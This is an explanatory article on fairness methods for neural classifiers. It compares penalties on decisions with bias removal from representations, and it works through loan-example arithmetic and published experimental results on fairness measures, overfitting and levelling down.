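# Fairness in neural classifiers: constraining the training objective or removing bias from representations

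## Two places to intervene, and how fairness is measured

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably will not. Lenders use classifiers to filter applications, police forces use them to decide where to send officers, and courts consult them on bail and parole. Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning study how to keep such decisions from depending unfairly on a protected attribute, such as race or gender.

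Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through successive layers of computation. A developer can try to make a network fairer by intervening in two main places. The developer can add a penalty for unfair decisions to the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The developer can also remove information about the protected attribute from the network's internal representation, which is the vector of numbers it computes for each person before making a decision.

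A classifier may need a fairness intervention even when nobody intends to discriminate. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting who will reoffend. The data record arrests rather than crimes, and police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily. A network that fits those data well reproduces this skew.

### The encoder and the head

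X denotes a person's input features, S the protected attribute, Y the true label (say, whether an applicant is qualified) and Ŷ the classifier's decision. Cutting the network at one of its hidden layers gives an encoder, f, which turns the input into a representation Z = f(X), and a head, g, which turns the representation into a decision Ŷ = g(Z). Ordinary training adjusts both parts together to minimise a classification loss, a number that grows as the decisions depart from the true labels.

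Fairness training adds another term, with a weight λ that sets how much accuracy the developer is willing to trade for it. The training-objective approach, also called the algorithmic approach, minimises

classification loss(Ŷ, Y) + λ × unfairness(Ŷ, S, Y),

while the representational approach, in its simplest form, minimises

classification loss(Ŷ, Y) + λ × dependence(Z, S).

Training works backwards from each penalty through the computations that produced it, so a penalty on Ŷ changes both the head and the encoder, while a penalty on Z changes only the encoder. The head learns from whatever information is left in Z. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) measure how much Z depends on S with an adversary, an extra network that learns to predict S from Z while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A developer can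 also edit the representations of a network that is already trained, for instance by projecting out the directions that reveal S.

The head's only input is Z, so if Z is statistically independent of S, the head's decisions are too. But the decisions can also be independent of S when the hidden layer encodes each applicant's group, if the head does not use that information or uses it to offset a disparity.

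### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A simpler remedy would be to leave S out of the input, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss it as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features that predict the protected attribute. A person's name, for example, is not usually a protected attribute, but it can correlate strongly with gender or ethnicity, as Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. In redlining, the classic case, a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class.

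A proxy can combine several features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses an advertising network that used browsing history, location and shopping behaviour to place each visitor in one of 66 market segments. A credit card company then used the segment to choose which card to offer. A neural network can similarly combine features that are weak proxies on their own. Where group membership correlates with the label in the training data, computing a proxy for S lowers the classification loss, so training will tend to produce one even if the data have no column for gender.

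Deleting S can also do harm. Chouldechova and Roth imagine a majority whose members hire tutors for the SAT, a US college entrance test, take it several times and report only their best score, and a minority whose members do not. The same score then predicts different college performance in the two groups. If a classifier without access to group membership cannot fit both relationships, it will fit the majority's, because the majority contributes more to the average error. Computing the fairness measures below also requires knowing S for at least a sample of people. The usual methods for constraining the training objective and for removing bias from representations both use S during training, even when the finished network does not take it as an input.

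### Three measures on one example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. Half of group A is qualified, compared with a fifth of group B. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members whose true label is positive, which here means qualified. A classifier accepts 45 applicants from A and 12 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
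| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Accepted | 45 | 12 |
| Accepted and qualified | 40 | 10 |
| Accepted but unqualified | 5 | 2 |
| Selection rate | 45/100 = 0.45 | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 0.10 | 2/80 = 0.025 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B). Here the gap is 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. Some authors instead report the ratio, 0.12/0.45 ≈ 0.27, and compare it with the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the ratio should be at least 0.8.

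Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. The gap here is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Equalized odds, from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates, where the gap is 0.10 − 0.025 = 0.075. Both gaps favour group A, whose members are accepted more often whether or not they are qualified.

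Published figures for equalized odds are not always comparable, because papers combine the two gaps differently. *FairNN* (Hu, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2020) adds them, which gives 0.375 here on a scale from 0 to 2. The toolkit described in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) takes their mean, which gives about 0.19 for the same decisions.

Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The classifier correctly classifies 85 of the 100 applicants in group A (40 acceptances and 45 rejections) and 88 of the 100 in group B (10 acceptances and 78 rejections). Its accuracy is slightly higher for group B, even though it rejects half of that group's qualified applicants. Most of group B is unqualified, so a classifier can be accurate there by rejecting nearly everyone.

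The measures also imply different repairs. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, and the example shows both. First, a lender could reach parity by accepting 33 more people from group B, all of them unqualified. Selection rates would then match at 0.45, but the true positive rate in B would stay at 0.50 because no more qualified applicants would get loans. Second, parity rules out the perfect classifier, which equalized odds always permits. Accepting exactly the qualified applicants means accepting 50 from A and 20 from B, which produces no errors but a parity gap of 0.30.

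To satisfy equalized odds while leaving group A's results as they are, the classifier would have to accept 16 of the 20 qualified applicants in B and 8 of the 80 unqualified ones. That makes 24 acceptances, and a parity gap of 0.21 remains. The remainder is unavoidable. A group's selection rate equals

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

so if two groups share both error rates, their selection rates differ by (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates), here 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which means that the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless.

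Equalising error rates can also conflict with equalising precision, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. Before the equalized-odds repair, precision is 40/45 = 0.89 in A and 10/12 = 0.83 in B, close enough that someone could cite it to defend the classifier. After the repair, precision in B falls to 16/24 = 0.67. Chouldechova and Roth report that, except in trivial cases, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, involved the same conflict. According to Kilbertus, ProPublica reporters objected that error rates differed between black and white defendants, and the company behind the tool replied that a given score meant the same thing for both.

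The choice between measures depends largely on how much one trusts the label Y. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat Y as the truth about who is qualified. If Y records biased past decisions, equalising error rates against it preserves the bias. McNamara, Ong and Williamson note in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) that measures that ignore the label may suit such cases better. Hardt and colleagues' objections to such measures carry more weight when the label is sound.

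All these measures describe group averages, so they do not show whether similar individuals are treated alike. Dwork and colleagues propose individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose at hand, but it depends on an agreed measure of similarity, which is hard to find. Group averages also do not show how a disparity arose. In a well-known study of admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men because more of them had applied to competitive departments, but their rate within individual departments was slightly higher. Kilbertus shows that different causal histories can produce identical statistics, so no measure based only on decisions, labels and group membership can tell them apart.

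### Sorting methods by what they constrain

Textbooks and surveys usually divide fairness methods by stage. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing changes the output of a finished model. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications on tabular data and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with 70 using more than one. The stages correspond to what the developer has permission to modify, so someone who can only query a finished model has to use post-processing.

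To tell a constraint on decisions from a constraint on representations, one has to check whether the fairness term takes the decisions Ŷ or the representation Z as its input. The distinction goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which set its method apart from earlier penalties because it defined fairness on the intermediate representation and not on the decisions. The network assigns each person, with some probability, to one of a fixed set of prototypes. The fairness term compares how often the two groups are assigned to each prototype and does not use the decisions.

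Adversarial removal shows why the usual division is inadequate. It counts as in-processing because it changes the loss during training, but it constrains the hidden layer. A related method gives the adversary only the network's predictions, so it constrains decisions instead. *AI Fairness 360* and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) also list this version under in-processing. *AI Fairness 360* places Zemel and colleagues' method under pre-processing, although it has much the same aim as an adversary on the hidden layer.

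| Method | Usual category | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting training examples by group and label | Pre-processing | Decisions, through the loss |
| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | Pre-processing | Representation |
| Adversary that receives the predictions | In-processing | Decisions |
| Adversary that receives the hidden layer (Madras and colleagues) | In-processing | Representation |
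| Joint penalty (Hu and colleagues) | In-processing | Both |
| Separate acceptance thresholds for each group | Post-processing | Decisions, after training |
| Projection of a trained network's representations | Unsettled | Representation, after training |

The last row is unsettled because definitions of post-processing differ. Hort and colleagues count any work on a trained model, whereas *AI Fairness 360* reserves the term for methods that treat the model as a black box, which excludes projection because it needs access to the model's internals. The joint penalty is a hybrid because Hu and colleagues put one term on the representation and another, based on equalized odds, on the decisions.

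### The case for constraining decisions

Applicants experience a classifier's decisions rather than its internal representations. A developer worried about the 0.30 gap in true positive rates can penalise that gap during training, then count acceptances to see whether it closed. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that their own fairness term does not directly encode the aim of fair decisions. Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that a corrected representation does not guarantee a fair classifier, because the learning algorithm may still pick up peculiarities in the data that lead to discriminatory outcomes.

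The other argument concerns accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) counts a representation as fair only if every classifier built on it is fair. The best classifier on such a representation is therefore fair, so it cannot be more accurate than the best fair classifier built on the original data. It may well be less accurate, because the representation has to rule out unfair classifiers that nobody planned to train. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) goes further and proves that, when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded harms performance.

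### The case for cleaning the representation

The party that cares about fairness often does not train the head, although everything above assumes that it does. Dwork and colleagues distinguish a data owner, who holds information about individuals, from a vendor, who wants to classify them and whom the owner has no particular reason to trust. A penalty on decisions does not help the owner, because the vendor chooses the training objective, but the owner does control what data the vendor receives.

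McNamara and colleagues develop this into a "separation of concerns" among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, cleans the data; a data user, such as a bank, trains any classifier it likes on the result; and a regulator checks the producer's guarantees. The producer needs S to learn the cleaning function but does not need the bank's labels, which may be proprietary. The bank never needs S. In *Fair Representation* (2021), the fitted encoder does not need S either, so nobody has to ask new applicants for it.

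The guarantee follows from treating any decision as a guess about group membership, with "accept" meaning A and "reject" meaning B. In the loan example, this guess is wrong for 12 percent of group B and 55 percent of group A. The average, 0.335, is called the balanced error rate. One minus twice that rate is 0.33, which equals the demographic parity gap. This equality holds for every classifier, provided the groups are labelled so that the gap is positive. So if even the best possible guesser of S, working from the cleaned data, has a balanced error rate of 0.45, no decision made from those data can have a parity gap above 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. The bound holds whatever the bank intends, so it covers both types of vendor that Madras and colleagues distinguish: an indifferent one, who cares only about accuracy, and an adversarial one, who sets out to discriminate.

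McNamara and colleagues also define the "cost of mistrust" as the extra loss, counting both accuracy and fairness, compared with trusting a single party with all the data. They tested the scheme on census records, predicting income with gender protected, and on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, predicting reoffending with ethnicity protected. As they put more weight on hiding the protected attribute, the possible parity gap shrank and the cost of mistrust rose, but prediction errors increased only slightly.

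The ceiling depends on the best possible guesser, but in practice the producer trains a particular probe, a separate classifier that predicts S from the representation, and reports its error. If that probe scores 0.45 and a stronger one would score 0.30, the true ceiling on the gap is 0.40, not 0.10. Chouldechova and Roth warn that downstream users with more powerful models may recover what the producer tried to hide, and *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) observes that existing methods gave guarantees only against users specified in advance. *FARE* (2022) therefore argues that producers must supply certificates, which are proven upper limits on the unfairness of any classifier trained on their representations. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) found support for this worry in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, where they used automated machine learning to search supposedly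 fair representations for the protected attribute, in an experiment with 225,000 model fits. They concluded that deterministic methods that do not coarsen the representation into discrete values have serious trouble removing the attribute.

Even with a perfect certificate, the hand-over argument is narrower than it first appears. The bound concerns demographic parity, which is defined without Y, so it can cover tasks the producer doesn't know about. The bound that Madras and colleagues derive for equalized odds requires an adversary that also receives the label, so its guarantee applies only to a known task. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.20, a representation with no trace of S would force the bank to select both groups at equal rates, and by the arithmetic above, no useful classifier could then satisfy equalized odds. The argument is strongest when outsiders will train the head and parity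 is the standard they should meet. A lender that builds its own encoder and head for one loan decision has much less reason to accept this limitation.

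## Putting fairness into the training objective

A lender that trains its own network can apply the fairness term directly to the decisions, but the most obvious term, based on selection rates, usually can't guide training. Suppose the network gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps by following the gradient, which measures how the objective changes when a weight changes slightly. A slight change in a weight shifts every score a little but usually moves nobody across 0.5, so the selection rates stay the same and their gradient is zero. Most methods therefore penalise a quantity that varies more smoothly than the decisions.

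### Penalising the gap in mean scores

The simplest such penalty is the squared difference between the groups' mean scores. If the mean scores in the loan example are 0.45 for group A and 0.12 for group B, the same as the selection rates, the penalty is (0.45 − 0.12)² = 0.1089. Each group has 100 members, so each person's score has a weight of 1/100 in the group's mean. With λ = 1, the penalty's gradient is 2 × 0.33 / 100 = 0.0066 for each score in A and −0.0066 for each score in B. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty lowers every score in A and raises every score in B, whether or not the person is qualified.

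For some of these people, the classification loss opposes the penalty. A network usually produces a score by passing an unbounded number, the logit, through an S-shaped curve whose slope at score p is p(1 − p). For a qualified applicant in A who scores 0.6, the slope is 0.24, so the penalty pushes the logit down with a gradient of size 0.0066 × 0.24 ≈ 0.0016. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, averaged over all 200 applicants, pushes it up with one of size (1 − 0.6)/200 = 0.0020. The applicant's score therefore still rises at λ = 1, but would fall at λ = 2.

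The penalty's gradient shrinks with the gap, to 0.001 per person at a gap of 0.05, so a fixed λ tends to narrow the gap without closing it. Penalising the absolute difference instead keeps the gradient at 0.01 per person until the gap reaches zero, though training may then repeatedly overshoot zero in both directions.

Other fairness measures change only which people are averaged over. Equal opportunity averages over qualified applicants only. If the means are 0.80 for group A and 0.50 for group B, the squared penalty has a gradient of 0.012 for each of the 50 qualified people in A and −0.03 for each of the 20 in B. Equalized odds adds the same term for unqualified applicants.

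In practice, a network trains on small batches and re-estimates the gap from each one. If group B makes up 5 percent of the data, a batch of 64 contains about three of its members, so their mean score is a very noisy estimate of the group's mean.

### From a penalty to a constraint

With a penalty, the developer picks λ and learns afterwards how large a gap remains. With a constraint, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap and leaves the algorithm to find the most accurate classifier within it. An early version comes from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, who wanted classifiers that would satisfy the 80 percent rule. The rule was too irregular to optimise directly, so they limited the covariance between the protected attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, d, which is positive on the accepting side:

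|(1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × d(xᵢ)| ≤ c.

Here sᵢ is 0 or 1 according to the person's group, s̄ is its average, and c is the limit. With two groups of equal size, this covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' mean distances, so the constraint closely resembles the penalty on mean scores. Unlike scores, distances have no upper limit, so a single applicant far inside the boundary can offset many who are just outside it. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a variant for equalized odds that computes the covariance only over people the classifier gets wrong.

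Zafar and colleagues applied the constraint to logistic regression and support vector machines, two older kinds of classifier. The constrained problem is convex for both, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also offered the reverse formulation, which minimizes the covariance without exceeding the extra classification loss an employer will tolerate. On census and bank-marketing data, tighter limits on the covariance gave more equal selection rates, but they acknowledge that they only observed this link and could not derive it.

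With a neural network, the problem is no longer convex, because d depends on the weights through several layers. A developer can still alternate between updating the weights and adjusting λ, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. But Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, report that there is no standard, widely accepted method for constrained training of deep networks. They built a benchmark from US census data and used it to compare three recently proposed algorithms that nobody had yet implemented.

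### Turning a constraint into reweighted training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the actual accept-or-reject decisions. They avoid the zero gradient by never differentiating the constraint. They convert it into a penalty for accepting members of each group and solve the resulting problem with an ordinary learning algorithm.

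Suppose the constraint is demographic parity, the groups are equal in size, and every classification error has a loss of 1. The constraint then adds 0.3 to the loss for accepting someone from group A and subtracts 0.3 for accepting someone from group B. For each applicant, the decision with the lower loss becomes the training label, and the difference between the two losses becomes the weight.

| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Training label | Weight |
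|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 0.3 | 1 | Accept | 0.7 |
| Unqualified, group A | 1.3 | 0 | Reject | 1.3 |
| Qualified, group B | −0.3 | 1 | Accept | 1.3 |
| Unqualified, group B | 0.7 | 0 | Reject | 0.7 |

Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train on this table. If the penalty rises above 1, the method relabels qualified applicants in A as rejections, so it can change labels as well as weights. After each round, the method measures the new classifier's selection rates, raises the penalty wherever the constraint is violated, and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between one player who sets penalties and another who picks classifiers, and they prove that the average of the classifiers from all rounds approaches the best trade-off.

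The result is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A developer who finds this unacceptable can instead try a grid of penalty weights and keep the best single classifier, but the grid soon becomes too large. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

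On new data, the method is guaranteed to have an error close to the lowest that any classifier of the same type could achieve under the constraint. The guaranteed limit on the remaining violation shrinks as each group grows, typically with the square root of its size, so a group a hundred times larger has a limit ten times smaller. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on four datasets, the method generally matched or beat the pre-processing and post-processing methods they compared it with, but these tests used logistic regression and boosted decision trees rather than neural networks. The proof assumes that each round finds the best classifier for the current weights, which neural network training cannot guarantee, and each round requires training another network.

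The tolerance setting limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the overall rate. One group can be above the overall rate and another below it, so the gap between them can be twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes for the grid-search version. A developer who enters 0.05 may get a gap of 0.10. The method also cannot equalise precision, because precision is an average over accepted applicants, and who they are depends on the classifier.

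### Balancing the groups during training

Weighting the training examples can also reduce a gap without an explicit constraint. In the loan example, 50 of the 70 qualified applicants belong to A, so A dominates what the network learns about qualified people. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, give the two groups equal influence within the qualified class. Each qualified applicant in A would get a weight of 70/(2 × 50) = 0.70 and each in B a weight of 70/(2 × 20) = 1.75, so that both groups contribute a total of 35.

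The choice of what to balance matters a great deal. Han, Baldwin and Cohn predicted which of 28 professions people held from their online biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured the gender gap in true positive rates for each profession and combined the gaps into a single figure.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Equal weight for men and women overall | 82.3 | 15.6 |
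| Equal numbers of men and women within each profession | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Equal weight for every combination of gender and profession | 74.7 | 7.4 |

Balancing the overall numbers of men and women had almost no effect, because the data already contained similar numbers of each. The problem was their uneven distribution across professions. The third row comes from discarding examples, which cut the training set from 257,000 biographies to 37,000. Reweighting the full set towards the same balance gave lower accuracy (75.7 percent) and a larger gap (13.9 points).

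Fixed weights do not change if a gap persists during training. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) checks each group's loss after every pass through the data and adjusts the make-up of the next batches. For equal opportunity in the loan example, qualified applicants from A and B would start as 25 and 10 percent of each batch. If B's loss is higher, FairBatch shifts the shares by a fixed step, say to 24 and 11 percent. The developer only has to replace the batch-selection code, which takes a single line. Roh and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for one gap under mild conditions that convex losses usually meet, but they have no guarantee for neural networks.

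A third way is to write the comparison between groups into the loss. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) penalise the absolute difference between each group's average loss and the overall average, among people with the same true label. This approximates equal opportunity because the cross-entropy loss of a qualified applicant is −log(score), so a group's average loss roughly tracks the logarithm of its true positive rate. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) extends the argument for such approximations to tasks with more than two classes. Shen and colleagues also show that their penalty amounts to updating the groups' weights at every training step, adding λ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracting λ from the weight of the other.

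The methods were tested on classifying tweets as happy or sad, where the protected attribute was whether a tweet resembled African American English or Standard American English. In the training data, 80 percent of the tweets resembling African American English were happy, and 80 percent of those resembling Standard American English were sad. The network trained without any of the methods had a gap of 40.2 points. Fixed reweighting reduced it to 14.7, FairBatch to 15.4 and the group-specific loss to 10.8.

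All three also raised the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, from 72 to between 75 and 76. But the researchers had balanced the test set so that dialect no longer predicted mood, and a network that relied on dialect was bound to do badly there. If the network were used where the skew in the training data still held, giving up that cue could reduce accuracy.

### Choosing the measure and its weight

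The developer has to decide which gap to penalise before deciding how to penalise it. As with measurement, the choice depends largely on how far the labels can be trusted. Penalising several measures at once does not remove the need to choose, because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, their guarantees become empty when the constraints contradict each other.

Developers choose the weight λ by trial and error. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments with methods that change training, including mean-gap penalties for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. In most cases, a larger weight gave a smaller gap, usually with some loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore train with a range of weights, plot accuracy against the gap on validation data, and choose a point on the curve. Shen and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest gap among those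 whose accuracy stayed close to the best achievable.

Each weight needs more than one run. On tabular and image data, *FFB* found that fairness varied more than accuracy during training, so a lucky run can make a weight look better than it is. *FFB* got steadier results by stopping only once the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, had become very small. It also found that some popular test datasets have hardly any gap to remove. In one task based on US census data, the selection rates of men and women differed by only 0.2 percentage points before any fairness method was applied.

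### Giving the network the attribute

The developer also has to choose whether the finished network takes S as an input. Even without S, a penalty on decisions can reward the network for inferring group membership from proxies. Including S can help when the same feature means different things in different groups, as with the SAT scores.

In the simplest group-aware design, all groups share one encoder but each has its own head, so the heads can weigh the same representation differently. However, each head learns only from its own group, so in the loan example group B's head would have just 20 qualified applicants to learn from.

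Han, Baldwin and Cohn instead use a shared encoder for everyone plus a separate encoder for each group. A gate takes the attribute as input and switches on the encoder for the person's group. A single head then receives the outputs of that encoder and the shared one. They tested this on the same collection of tweets.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 31.0 |
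| Gate alone | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Balanced training alone | 74.0 | 21.5 |
| Gate and balanced training | 74.9 | 13.8 |

The gate alone more than doubled the gap. In the skewed training data, dialect by itself predicts the mood of 80 percent of the tweets, and the gate let the network use that shortcut directly. Balanced training removed the shortcut, and the group encoders then improved both accuracy and fairness. Extra capacity does not explain the improvement, because a standard network with slightly more parameters than the gated one had almost the same gap as the smaller standard network.

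If the attribute is missing when the network makes a decision, the gate can average the outputs of the group encoders. When the attribute is available, a developer can still tune the mixture. On the tweets, the mixture with the smallest gap on the development data gave most of the weight to the encoder for the *other* group, and it reduced the gap on the test data to 7.1 points without rebalancing the training data. Settings like these depend explicitly on each person's group, so a lender would need to know whether the law allows them.

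### When the mean scores match but the decisions differ

A penalty on the difference between two groups' mean scores can be almost zero while the decisions remain very unequal. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.49. The means are 0.50 and 0.49, so the squared penalty is 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.5, a lender accepts half of A and nobody from B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.48, the gap reverses, because it accepts all of B and still only half of A.

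The developer has to apply the threshold and count acceptances to notice this. If the threshold may change later, it helps to compare the whole distribution of scores. One such measure in *FFB* is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of each group that scores below any given value. In this example the area is 0.40, although the means differ by only 0.01.

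There are several remedies, each with a drawback. The penalty can use a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold to imitate the step from rejection to acceptance. In this example, the curve would have to be extremely steep to separate 0.49 from 0.50, and it would then be flat at 0.1 and 0.9, so the gradient there would again be zero. Training can instead penalise any statistical dependence between scores and group membership. *FFB* includes one such penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. It needs enough members of each group in a batch to compare their distributions. The reductions method avoids the original problem because it counts decisions, but it requires repeated training.

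### Gaps that close only on the training data

A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. It then makes few errors on either group, so a penalty on the gap in error rates has little to correct in the training data, even if error rates differ between groups of new applicants. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* that this makes methods developed for simpler classifiers unreliable in deep networks.

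One of their experiments trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not. Without a fairness penalty, the network's AUC, averaged over the conditions, differed between male and female patients by 0.002 on the training data and 0.047 on the test data. A penalty for equalized odds raised the test gap to 0.087, and a penalty for unequal selection rates raised it to 0.076. Computing the penalties on held-out data did not help either, leaving test gaps between 0.054 and 0.091.

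These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The test set contained only 234 images, so chance could have moved the gaps considerably. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the gaps for the untreated network and the three penalties applied to the training data were all between 0.005 and 0.011. The penalties also did not target AUC. Adding the same amount to every score in one group changes the group's selection rate but not the ranking within it, so the group's AUC stays the same. Cherepanova and colleagues call the penalties "bad proxies" for the gap they measured.

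The equalized odds penalty did not quite measure equalized odds either. Its formula divides by the size of the whole group, whereas a false positive rate divides by the number of unqualified people in the group. If both groups in the loan example had a false positive rate of 0.10, the formula would give 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B, and so penalise a difference in false positive rates that does not exist.

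Cherepanova and colleagues' face recognition experiment is better evidence because it used the intended measure and a test set of 9,177 images. The untreated network recognised men more accurately than women, so they changed the training objective to separate female faces more widely from one another. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On people who were not in the training set, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, an increase that a developer would have missed by testing only on people from the training set.

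Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied the problem on smaller tabular datasets. They define fairness overfitting as the difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the training data. On COMPAS records of criminal defendants, they found it in the untreated network and in all three penalised networks. Some penalties made it slightly smaller than in the untreated network, and others made it up to twice as large.

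They also prove an upper limit on this difference for demographic parity. The limit grows with how much the network's weights depend on the particular people in the training data, and with the quantity 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. With 200 people, that quantity is about 0.020 for an even split and 0.051 for a split of 180 to 20, so imbalance alone makes the limit more than twice as loose. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and label, which in the loan example is the 20 qualified people in B.

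They therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples and gender as the protected attribute, balanced batches had the following effect on the parity gap in new data.

| Penalty | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover (shared information between predictions and group) | 0.136 | 0.126 |

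The benefit was smaller with less data. With 250 examples, balancing reduced the gap under the mean-score penalty only from 0.056 to 0.042. Balanced batches add no new people from the smaller group, so the theorem motivates balancing but does not fully explain it. The comparison covers only the gap, so a developer would still have to check how balancing affects accuracy.

*FFB* measured a gap of about 0.13 between men and women in the same COMPAS data when no fairness method was applied. Compared with that gap, the mean-score penalty generalized quite well to new people, even with ordinary batches. Overfitting can make a gap measured on training data misleading, but penalties can still be useful, at least in small networks on tabular data.

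Given Laakom and colleagues' results and the face recognition experiment, the developer should measure the gap on people who played no part in training or in the choice of λ, and who are as unfamiliar to the network as future applicants will be. The developer also needs enough of these people to estimate the gap precisely. With 20 qualified applicants in B and a true positive rate of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 625 qualified applicants from B alone.

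### Closing a gap at someone's expense

A gap measures only the difference between two groups, so levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off, closes it just as well as helping the other group. In the loan example, the lender could reject 15 of the 40 qualified applicants it now accepts from A. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.50, which satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but nobody in B would have gained anything.

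On the census data, Zafar and colleagues' constrained classifiers selected men and women at similar rates by rejecting more men and accepting more women. On the bank data, where the task was to identify likely customers and age was the protected attribute, the classifiers accepted fewer people from the favoured age groups without accepting more from the others, because this reduced accuracy less.

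Cherepanova and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by giving half of the male face images the wrong identity during training. The accuracy gap between men and women on the test set fell from 4.6 to 1.3 points, but almost all of that change came from a 3.2-point drop in male accuracy. When they mislabeled 30 percent of the male images instead, about half of the reduction in the gap came from a 0.8-point rise in female accuracy.

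The group-specific loss of Shen and colleagues can encourage levelling down if the penalty's weight, λ, is too high. Qualified applicants in A make up a quarter of the loan data, so their loss starts with a weight of 0.25. While their loss is the lower one, the penalty subtracts λ from that weight. At λ = 0.3 the weight becomes −0.05, so misclassifying those applicants improves the training objective.

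Reporting each group's selection rates before and after the intervention, and not just the gap between them, is enough to show whether the gap narrowed because the classifier rejected more people from the favoured group. To prevent this, Zafar and colleagues separately limited the loss for each person in the favoured group whom the unconstrained classifier had accepted. The classifier then had to accept more people from the disadvantaged group, and in practice it accepted more from both. It was less accurate than the ordinary constrained classifier at the same ratio of selection rates.

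Another remedy is max-min training, which reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the higher loss, so harming the other group does not improve the objective. In the X-ray experiment, it left the average gap almost unchanged, at 0.049 compared with 0.047, but the average AUC rose from 0.816 to 0.840 for male patients and from 0.781 to 0.840 for female patients. The gap alone would not have shown this improvement, which is uncertain because there were only 234 test images.

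Taking something from the better-off group is sometimes justified. If the lender has money for only 57 loans, each extra loan to group B means one fewer for group A. Rejecting an unqualified applicant whom the lender had wrongly accepted corrects a mistake. The objection is strongest in cases like medical diagnosis, where making the network less accurate for one group of patients doesn't help the others.

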